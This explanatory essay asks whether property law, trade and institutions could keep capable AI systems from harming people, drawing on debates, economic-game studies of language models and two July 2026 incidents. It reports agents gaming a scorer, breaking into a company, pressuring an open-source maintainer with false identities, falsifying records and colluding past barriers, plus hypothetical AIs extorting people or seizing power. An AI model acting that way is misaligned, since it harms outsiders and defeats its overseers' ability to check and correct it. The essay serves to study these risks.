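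If AIs had rights, courts could also punish them by taking away some of their money or trading rights for a small offence, and all of them for a large one. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They would base each penalty on how much power the offence could bring the AI, even if it had not yet done any harm. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private.

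They admit that an AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. They reply that without rights it would attack almost at once, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict, though they concede that a later conflict could be harder to survive. This reply depends on the first table being right. If people could have controlled the AI without giving it rights, giving it rights might create a new danger.

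Some evidence about people supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, which found less religious violence where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment in Israel, researchers gave people the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. But trade can also change how people feel about each other, so these studies don't show whether it would encourage peace with an AI system that only calculates its own interests.

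### What people could still sell

The value of future trade depends on whether people have anything to offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 of paid work, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster.

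An AI might hire people for the same reason, even if it did every job better. It could copy itself, so time would not limit it as it limits the lawyer, but chips or energy might. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible but was short of chips could pay people to maintain its servers and spend all its computing power on primes. If it were short of energy instead, people would be competitors, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

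Even an AI short of chips might pay people too little to live on. Comparative advantage means only that some exchange would benefit both sides. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work for less than the cost of feeding them. People, unlike horses, can own land and shares, and could live on the income if the AIs respected their property. Hanson imagined people retiring this way, which depends much more on law than on trade.

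People could also make an AI lose more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. Losing those chips would hurt AIs much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. But an AI could try to bribe or deceive whoever controlled the system, and the controllers could use it to blackmail everyone else.

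### Crimes that pay

In December 2024, Byrnes and Barnett debated whether a legal system could give selfish AIs good enough reasons to behave. Byrnes compared Barnett's proposal to handing burglars the money so they won't sneak around at night. He argued that wherever the law draws the line, a capable AI that wants something the law forbids will look for a way to get it.

Barnett replied with the example of an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it stole or used violence, people might imprison it or switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips. It could instead buy wire and build factories, if it were able to own property. He conceded that an AI that wanted to steal as an end in itself would remain dangerous, but thought that few AIs would want this.

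Byrnes answered that owning property would let the AI make more paperclips, but owning property and secretly committing a crime might let it make even more. He imagined an AI whose human business partners were managing their part of a contract badly, and which could expect to double its wealth if a new disease killed them. Byrnes thought the AI would release such a disease even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught.

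Whether the AI commits the crime depends on what else it has to lose. Suppose it owns 100 million, would have 200 million if it got away with the crime, and would lose everything if caught. With a 40 per cent chance of being caught, the crime leaves it with 0.6 × 200, or 120 million on average, so it commits the crime. Now suppose it also expects 100 million from lawful business, which it would lose too if caught. The crime is then worth 0.6 × 300, or 180 million, and honesty is worth 200 million, so it stays honest. The generous wage keeps the policewoman honest in the same way in Becker and Stigler's model, and both deterrents fail for the same reason when detection is rare. If the chance of being caught were 4 per cent, honesty would have to be worth more than 2.4 billion to deter the AI from a crime that gained it 100 million.

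A capable AI would also look for the crimes that people were least likely to detect. Barnett argued that starting a pandemic would be a poor choice for an AI in the near future, because it would cause a recession and the survivors, who would still control most of the physical world, would retaliate. That argument is plausible for a disaster that everyone would investigate, but it is less reassuring about a quiet fraud or harm that looked like an accident.

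Byrnes's example also shows a problem with the trade model, which treats all AIs as one player. AIs as a group might lose a lot if a pandemic killed their customers, but the AI that released it would bear only part of that loss and could keep the whole gain. Human criminals have the same incentive, and societies don't rely on the benefits of trade to stop them.

For the distant future, Barnett argued instead that as people lose power, AIs could harm them more easily but would gain less by it, just as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today. He recognised that people kill wild animals that don't threaten them because they want the land. But he thought humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. Negotiating would help people who owned things that AIs were willing to pay for,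 but an AI that could take the land without paying would not need to negotiate.

### When the bargain is extortion

Barnett also appealed to the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) tries to explain why rational states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they fight anyway because each has private information about its strength and something to gain by misrepresenting it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

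Salib and Goldstein give a simple example. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Fighting gives each side 40 per cent on average, so both prefer any agreement that gives them more than that. The same calculation gives very different results when the AI is stronger and war destroys less:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | What people could get by agreement |
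|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 2% | 1–3% |

A peaceful agreement exists in every row, but in the last row it leaves people with almost nothing. Byrnes made a more extreme version of this objection to Barnett. If AIs became strong enough, they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would prefer that to war, so it would count as a bargain in Fearon's sense.

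Byrnes called such agreements extortion and thought they would be common. Paying would also encourage further demands, perhaps a few minutes later and for much more. In the law merchant model, honest traders can refuse to pay a corrupt judge for this reason, but they risk losing only some business, while people who refused a much stronger AI could lose everything. Extortion also isn't always possible. An AI that could profit from secretly starting a pandemic might not be able to threaten one openly, because the threat would identify it. In that case there would be no bargain to prevent the crime.

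Barnett answered that people could still end up better off than if AI had never existed. Two per cent of an economy a hundred times larger would be twice everything people have now, and he said a comfortable retirement would be enough for him. This answer is reasonable if AIs would be content with the other 98 per cent, but if they are still getting stronger, they can demand a better deal next year, and no promise they make now will prevent that. Fearon recognised that a side that expects to lose power may attack early because it cannot trust its rival's promises, and people who expected AI to overtake them would be in that position. Fearon's theory supports Barnett's claim that agreements are usually possible, but it also explains why people and rapidly improving AIs might fail to reach one.

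### Learning norms because they pay

Byrnes argued that people rarely look for ways to cheat because almost all care about fitting in. Barnett thought they rarely do so because cheating usually fails. He said that when cheating starts to work, people copy those who do it, as students did when they found ChatGPT could write their essays. Schools then change the rules until cheating no longer works.

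On this view, societies adopted contracts and property after long trial and error, because these institutions helped people cooperate. People weren't born respecting them, and came to care about the related norms only later. Barnett inferred that rational AIs facing the same problems would learn similar motives.

Byrnes replied that people learn from their culture which norms to follow, but care about following them because of an innate drive, which he later named Approval Reward. He added that neither he nor Barnett had spent months studying how to get away with theft, so neither was well placed to say that it is unprofitable. He suspected that if they put as much effort into this as they did into economics or AI, they would find profitable crimes. He also described an acquaintance he considered a sociopath who had risen to lead research at a major university, but a single case is weak evidence.

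The evidence about people partly supports each view. The studies of taxpayers and traffic lights partly fit Barnett's view that norms depend on success and imitation. But some people said they would wait at the light whatever others did, and many receptionists wrote to return a stranger's money. Those people either had a motive that didn't depend on the reward or had learned a habit that outlasted it.

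An AI could learn that honesty benefits it without learning to care about honesty. Barnett's own account of cheating students predicts that such an AI would stop being honest when honesty no longer benefited it. His argument would be stronger if AIs formed lasting habits, as some people do. But a human clerk may be honest out of habit partly because she never reconsiders whether to be, and an AI that is good at planning might reconsider constantly with little effort.

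### Rules without norms

By 2025, Byrnes had concluded that "norm" was a misleading word for rules among AIs that feel no wish to follow them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says that such rules would have to be self-enforcing, even against a large coalition that agreed to replace them with rules that suited all its members better. AIs as a group might be such a coalition, since each could be better off if they agreed to take everything people owned and divide it among themselves.

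If superintelligent AIs did make such rules among themselves, he thinks they might do it by merging. Two AIs would jointly build a successor that pursued both their goals, then shut themselves down, so neither would be left to break the agreement. People can't merge this way, so AIs could have a very secure legal order among themselves that offered people no protection.

A bleaker view is that even our present institutions have survived only because no capable outsider has tried to overthrow them. Police and courts deal mostly with people who want to get rich or settle a quarrel within the existing order, and who would gain little from its collapse. History offers some support for this view, although outsiders have tried. In 1717 the Mughal emperor let the English East India Company trade in Bengal without paying customs duties, and it traded there profitably for decades. In 1757, after the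 ruler of Bengal had captured its settlement at Calcutta, the Company defeated his much larger army, largely because it had secretly promised one of his commanders the throne. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

The East India Company took control of Bengal without having to defeat every institution there. It found powerful people inside them who were willing to change sides, and at first it kept many of the existing tax officials. A capable AI might be able to do the same. Modern states do resist capable outsiders, though. Foreign intelligence services constantly try to recruit their officials and usually fail to take control of the country. But these services have few agents of their own, and those agents can be caught, while a successful AI could make thousands of copies of itself.

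### One law or two

Hanson's hope depends on AIs applying the same property law to people as to each other. Guive Assadi similarly argues for giving AIs property rights on the grounds that AIs who own property will be reluctant to attack a system that protects it. Barnett added that strong AIs might protect weaker parties because today's best AI may soon be weaker than its successors, so it would benefit from a rule against robbing those who can't defend themselves.

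People have often kept property secure among themselves while taking it from others. In the 1820s, the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States farmed, traded with settlers and adopted a written constitution. Treaties guaranteed their land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia gave the land to its own citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave. Property rights among the settlers survived, and the courts went on to protect their titles to the land.

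The settlers, however, could be confident that nobody would ever classify them as Cherokee. AIs that differed widely in ability might be less certain who would lose property next. If stronger AIs could take property from people because people were weak, they could use the same reason against weaker AIs. A rule that allowed taking property only from biological owners would be much easier to keep from extending to AIs.

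Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has asked when expropriating people would be efficient. An AI that values a piece of land more than its owner does can usually buy it at a price that suits both. Taking it by force wastes resources and may frighten other owners into spending more on protection. Force becomes more attractive when the owners are too weak to resist and everyone else is sure they won't be next. It becomes less attractive when human and AI property are hard to separate. If AIs held shares in companies that people partly owned, and had lent money to others, confiscating human wealth would also destroy claims that belonged to AIs.

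The number of independent AIs also matters, but it affects the two arguments for peace in opposite ways. Many AIs with different goals would need some law to settle their disputes, and people might be able to share it. But each AI would also be tempted to commit profitable crimes that mostly harmed others. If all the AIs were copies with the same goal, they could easily prevent such crimes among themselves, and they would fit the model's assumption of a single trading partner. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI to reach human-level ability could plausibly act as a single player in this way. But such an AI would not need property law among its copies, so it could take everything people owned without endangering any law it relied on.

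## How AI systems behave in roles that people fill

The arguments about law and trade mostly rested on the assumption that AI systems follow rules only when they benefit from doing so. The systems that now answer letters, write software and check claims are mostly large language models, which don't obviously fit that description. They refuse some requests, apologise for mistakes and can explain why honesty matters. Researchers disagree about how far this behaviour reflects underlying motivation and whether it will last.

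### Imitation and reward

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. People in that text seek approval, make excuses and condemn cheats, so a model that predicts it well can produce similar behaviour. Its developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for giving answers that human raters like and for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes tests.

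*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and attributes this to imitation. Many people see this behaviour as a reason for hope, but pessimists reply that it is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as the models become more powerful.

The growing use of reinforcement learning is one reason to take the pessimists seriously. When a model's program passes its tests, the model gets the same reward whether it solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the tests. Byrnes's robot similarly learns to want its programmer to notice it following rules. If models get more of their ability from such rewards, the habits they copied from people may influence their behavior less, though how much less has to be tested.

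Byrnes takes no side on language models, because he doesn't expect them to scale to general intelligence. He calls a generally intelligent language model a contradiction, like a square circle, and thinks each camp is picturing a different half of it. In a reply to a reader, he argues that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, could go further, but he regards it as a ruthless maximiser. Today's language models combine imitation with training for results, so they don't fit neatly into either category. Institutions are using these models now, even if he is right that something else will replace them.

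### Sharing a common pot

Economic games are one way to test these models for prosocial behaviour. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play in groups of four, where each player could keep its points or give them to a common project. The project doubled the gifts and split them equally among the four players, so a player got back only half of its own gift. They ran each model 100 times and compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

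| Developer | Ordinary model: times it gave | Reasoning model: times it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same, with extended thinking: 93 |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. It gave its points 96 per cent of the time without the steps and 33 per cent of the time with 15 of them. Similarly, fewer people waited at the experimental traffic light after answering questions about the money. But reasoning barely changed Claude's choices, and DeepSeek's ordinary model usually kept its points even without reasoning, so free riding must also depend on how a developer trains a model.

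The models also responded to one another. When two copies of GPT-4o played ten rounds with two of o1, GPT-4o gave less as the game went on and o1 gave more, but the group ended up cooperating less than half the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. A user who wanted to beat the other players would therefore choose o1, the free rider, but if every user did so, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

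*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a choice of institution. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The researchers gave the agents no goal. Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and in 69 per cent of its decisions it gave at most a quarter of its tokens.

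The model o3-mini, however, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Its average earnings fell at the same time, from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, probably because it also punished more. Results at the highest setting varied widely, so the rise in contributions may partly be chance.

Most ordinary models kept up cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment, players punished about 1.7 times for every reward, whereas GPT-4o never punished and Llama almost never did. Avoiding punishment is efficient in a group of cooperators, because punishment destroys wealth. But it is unclear how such agents would respond to a persistent cheat, and GPT-4o's declining gifts in Li and Shirado's mixed groups are not encouraging.

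Poor results in these games can also come from bad planning. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) simulated villages of AI agents that shared a resource, such as a lake whose fish stock recovered each month if the agents left enough fish. Even the best model sustained the resource in only about half the runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. This suggests that some agents had failed to foresee the collapse, and that this kind of reasoning can support restraint.

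Newer models seem more selfish at first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player does better by defecting. The recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points. A person who accepted that instruction would also defect, so the result shows that the models follow instructions and understand the game, but it tells us little about what they would do without that instruction. Older models can be extremely generous when they answer without reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 contributed to a common project at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whether it saw no previous rounds or 80. This looks more like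 a fixed habit than the conditional cooperation that most people show.

The more useful part of *CoopEval* concerns institutions. Its researchers added one of several arrangements to each game and measured how far it moved the models from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1):

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 0.23–0.32 |
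| The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for everyone who authorises it | 0.70 |
| A contract that the players propose and vote on | 0.80 |

A contract can require a party that cheats to pay so much that cheating no longer benefits it, as in Salib and Goldstein's model. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most, cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 per cent under contracts, mediators and repeated play.

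This is good evidence for the institutional account. The models were instructed to be selfish and usually gave selfish reasons, yet they cooperated when the rules made cooperation serve their interests. Reputation, which the law merchant relied on, worked much less well. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so they did not reward good behaviour.

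However, software run by the researchers enforced every contract, and no player could interfere with it. The models were playing what Hurwicz called the legal game. In the true game, a selfish player can also attack whoever enforces the contracts.

### Instructions to cheat

Most AI systems in offices act on someone else's behalf, so their generosity may matter less than what they do when an employer asks them to cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studies both the people who give such instructions and the people and machines that receive them.

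Participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing an exact rule for it, choosing example data for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through an exact rule | about 75% |
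| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through the dial | about 15% |

People found it easier to cheat when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly. Human managers can cheat this way by demanding better figures without asking how their staff will produce them, but they usually need the staff to cooperate.

Köbis and colleagues tested whether staff would comply with instructions that 390 people wrote in ordinary language. They gave the instructions to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply, and to the language model GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In another version, participants earned money and declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross.

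Human and machine agents nearly always complied when asked to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while machines complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Giving machines the instructions written for people, and people those written for machines, made no important difference.

If a hundred taxpayers each employed an assistant and ten wanted to hide their whole income, then at these rates human assistants would hide it for at most about three or four of the ten, and machines for six or more. More taxpayers could also ask for this if the software offered something like the dial.

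The models complied with requests to cheat less often in the tax game, perhaps because their training text contains many warnings about tax fraud. An explicit ban on misreporting also reduced cheating, especially when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. The models seem to have mainly followed the clearest instruction they had, whereas many of the human agents refused to cheat even though no one had forbidden it.

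The comparison probably makes people seem more willing to refuse than they are at work, because participants who refused lost only a small payment, while an employee may lose her job. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained later ones to refuse more often. But GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the warnings, so newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect.

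In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let participants see agents' past reports before choosing one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose completely dishonest machines more readily than completely dishonest people. A company whose AI refuses to cheat could therefore lose customers to one whose AI cheats.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In the die game, somebody asked the machine to cheat. In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents broke rules without being told to, and their actions reached people outside the test.

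OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records. Their account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

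Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unnoticed errors in the test. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined although they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. The great majority of agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

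The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the other incident on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

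Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one long episode, but the models clearly did not all behave alike.

### Bad motives or weak controls

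Both incidents are evidence that habits learned from human text do not reliably restrain capable agents. Nobody asked the agents to deceive a maintainer or break into a company. An honest employee given an impossible task would normally report that it was impossible, and the same models can presumably explain why that is the right thing to do.

The agents' aims and beliefs are harder to determine. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, and an agent that thinks everything is a simulation may not believe it is harming anyone. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to investigate which "motives" produce such behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Until they do, the incidents show that the agents pursued a goal through acts a decent person would reject, but not that they lacked every motive to follow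 norms.

Some of the agents' behaviour even resembled following norms. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that divided up the work, adopted signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and warned newcomers away from information that might disqualify them. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. This could be the kind of loyalty that Serpico's colleagues expected of him. The agents may also have had little to lose, because some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Either way, agents that cooperate well with each other are not necessarily safe for anyone else.

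The institutions were weak as well. OpenAI's barriers between agents failed. AISI had given its agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Errors in some of its tasks also led agents to think there was no permitted solution. These conditions were unusual, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

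Within hours, OpenAI's agents found a simple way to fake their answers. But they predicted that the scorer would check the records of their work and detect the faking, so they explored ways to falsify the records and tamper with the scorer itself. The investigators found no evidence that such a check existed. About 7 per cent of the records they examined contained small falsifications. Auditing the Indonesian road projects may have had a similar side effect, since project heads' relatives got more jobs afterwards. An audit that blocks one form of cheating can encourage others, and more capable agents will find more ways to cheat.

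The investigators' account also has limits. They relied on AI systems for much of the analysis because they had so many records, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

The open-source maintainer's refusal supports both accounts of social order. The project's rules gave him the power to reject code from strangers, and he chose to use it despite pressure from what looked like several impatient users. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. An obliging AI reviewing the code in his place might have accepted it.

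### Rulers who need other people

By refusing orders, people have often protected things more important than a piece of software. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with a brigade of rebellious troops, and the elected government fled. Many senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders. The central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off electricity. Kapp gave up after four days because, although he controlled the streets, he could not run the country without clerks, engine drivers and bank officials.

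Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and officials to administer his orders, which gives many people some power to stop him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might replace these people with systems that obeyed only him.

The loyalty could be open, as when a head of government orders the army to buy systems that follow his instructions. It could also be secret, if somebody inside an AI company trained a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a model could pass its hidden loyalty on to later models it helped build, until one of them controlled weapons. They also worry that a small group with sole access to the most capable systems could plan a coup with far more skilled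 labour than anyone trying to prevent it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human influence that requires neither a coup nor a hostile AI. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and workers, who can demand something in return. As AI systems take over more of the work, a government could draw its revenue from them and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition would discourage any one company or country from holding back on adopting AI.

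Rulers of some states that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. This suggests that citizens can keep their power after the state stops needing their labour, but Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries.

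Anthropic has tried to give its models part of the role that these people play. Its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands". It warns that replacing soldiers, officials and employees with AI could remove this check, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these hands and refuse to help, even if the orders come from Anthropic. A company's intentions do not guarantee how its model will behave. Most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded came from an Anthropic model, though in a very different situation.

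### Whether AI could refuse more reliably

People are an unreliable check. During the Kapp putsch, army commanders declined to send troops against the rebels, so refusal endangered the elected government before other refusals saved it. In many of the worst cases, hardly anyone refuses. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that was ordered in July 1942 to murder the Jews of Józefów in Poland. The commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to do it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once, although others avoided the shooting later. Browning gives much weight to the pressure to conform, since men who stepped forward left the work to their comrades and looked weak in front of them. The wish for approval, which keeps a tax clerk honest among honest colleagues, helped to keep these men obedient.

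An AI soldier might be better than a human one at refusing illegal orders. It has no family to threaten and no career to lose, and it need not be susceptible to pressure from comrades. Its developer could test it with thousands of illegal orders before deployment, which no army can do with a recruit. If it refused all of them, that would be better evidence of how it would respond to such orders in service than anyone has for a human battalion. Such a system would make a coup harder than it is today.

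Whether an AI system refuses an order depends largely on who controls its training. A president can dismiss an official who refuses, as Nixon did, but he then has to find a willing successor in public view. Someone with full access to a model can change it privately. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ten additional training examples could remove many of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models. Developers have better defences now, but a government that owned its military AI could require the developer to deliver it without them.

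AI systems that refuse orders too readily are also dangerous. If an army's AI systems judged every order for themselves, they could protect it from a tyrant, but the army would then depend on their judgement. They might refuse a lawful order because they misunderstood the constitution or had been deceived about the facts. A human officer can make the same mistake, but all officers are unlikely to make it at once, as the AI systems might.

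### Copies as colleagues

A thousand copies of one model could all make that mistake at once, because they share the same training and weaknesses. People who are each unlikely to refuse an order can still provide strong protection as a group, but only if they decide independently. Suppose that a plan to close a parliament needs 1,000 soldiers and fails if at least 100 refuse. If each soldier independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, about 200 will refuse and the plan will almost certainly fail. If the soldiers are copies that always decide alike, there is an 80 per cent chance that none refuses.

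Real soldiers are not fully independent, since they watch one another, as they did in Seoul in December 2024. Copies of a model also differ somewhat, because developers usually build some randomness into the model's answers and each copy receives different information. The example therefore exaggerates the contrast, but soldiers are still more independent of one another than copies of a model are.

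Even if every copy of a model refused illegal orders 99 per cent of the time, a ruler with private access to one copy could try different wordings and cover stories until one worked, then send it to the whole army. If each version had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, he would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that worked within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300. A human conspirator can't practise this way, because each officer he approaches may report him. If one officer in ten would do so, the chance that somebody exposes the plot reaches 88 per cent after 20 conversations.

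Ordinary offices face the same problem on a smaller scale. Three auditors that are copies of one model, like the panel whose members always act alike, add little to the judgement of one. A forger who finds a fake invoice that passes the model's checks can use it against every tax office that relies on that model. But shared training also lets a developer who finds the weakness correct it in every copy at once, whereas retraining human staff would take years.

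Agents that start out separate may also find each other. Wijk and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's agents formed teams with others that had exactly the same task. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. An office that assigned one agent to check another would be relying on them not to team up.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that existing models of mixed societies of people and machines typically treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company or serve one interest group might act together. The same models suggest that a small share of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in a whole population. Coordinated agents could presumably also do much to undermine it.

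Using AI auditors from several developers helps, but less than one might expect, because they may still make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of many language models and found that, on one large set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

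## Preparing institutions and AI systems for each other

An institution can prepare for AI systems by depending less on the honesty of whoever works in it. Using AI auditors from several developers is one small way to do this, and it fits the view that order rests on incentives and checks. If order rests on motives, developers should also try to build AI systems that want to follow norms even when nobody could force them to. Researchers have published detailed proposals for both approaches but have tested very few of them.

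### Making rule-breaking unprofitable

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers cannot guarantee what an AI agent will want. In one experiment it cites, an AI learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents may also disregard instructions that get in their way, and agents that behave well alone may collude when they meet.

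Pierucci and colleagues would therefore leave the agents' goals alone and change what agents gain by breaking rules. Their framework has five main steps:

1. Designers write each rule in a fixed form, stating whom it applies to, what they must or must not do, in what circumstances, and what happens if they break it.
2. They publish the rules in a document that machines can read. It lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and every permitted move between them.
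3. A monitoring program, called the Oracle, compares the agents' observable actions with the rules and opens a case when it finds evidence of a violation.
4. A second program, the Controller, imposes the penalty that the document prescribes. Every decision goes into a log for later audit.
5. An agent that behaves well for long enough regains its standing, so it has a reason to stop breaking rules even after a fine.

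As with a tax clerk, the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, after accounting for the chance of detection. Pierucci and colleagues' proof doesn't cover conspiracies, and several agents acting together might stop the Oracle from detecting violations.

Human institutions also use shame, reputation and moral commitment. Pierucci and colleagues rely on formal penalties alone because they think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. Much then depends on how well the people writing the rules anticipate abuses. A decent clerk who discovers an unforeseen way to cheat pensioners usually won't use it, but an agent that responds only to listed penalties has no reason to hold back.

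They also argue that an institution is easier to check than its members, because designers need to check its rules only once, however many agents join. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together. But whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the agents can do, so designers would have to check the rules again whenever a more capable agent arrived. They would still have to consider what large groups of agents could do together.

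### Fines for colluding machines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the framework in a companion paper, also with the main title *Institutional AI*. They put language models in charge of two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms could compete in both products, or keep prices high by each making only one. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past results and kept notes.

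The experiment copied a market from a study by Lin and colleagues. Using that study's reported costs and demand, I calculate that two competing firms would each earn about 1,444 a round, and two that divided the market perfectly would each earn 1,800.

Dividing the market would therefore earn each firm about 356 more per round. The first level of fine took 35 per cent of a round's profit, or 630 from a firm earning 1,800. It would deter such a firm if the chance of a fine was at least 56 per cent. The highest level took the whole profit, so a chance of about 20 per cent would be enough.

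The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 71% |
| A written ban on collusion | 44% | 69% |
| Rules with monitoring and penalties | 6% | 24% |

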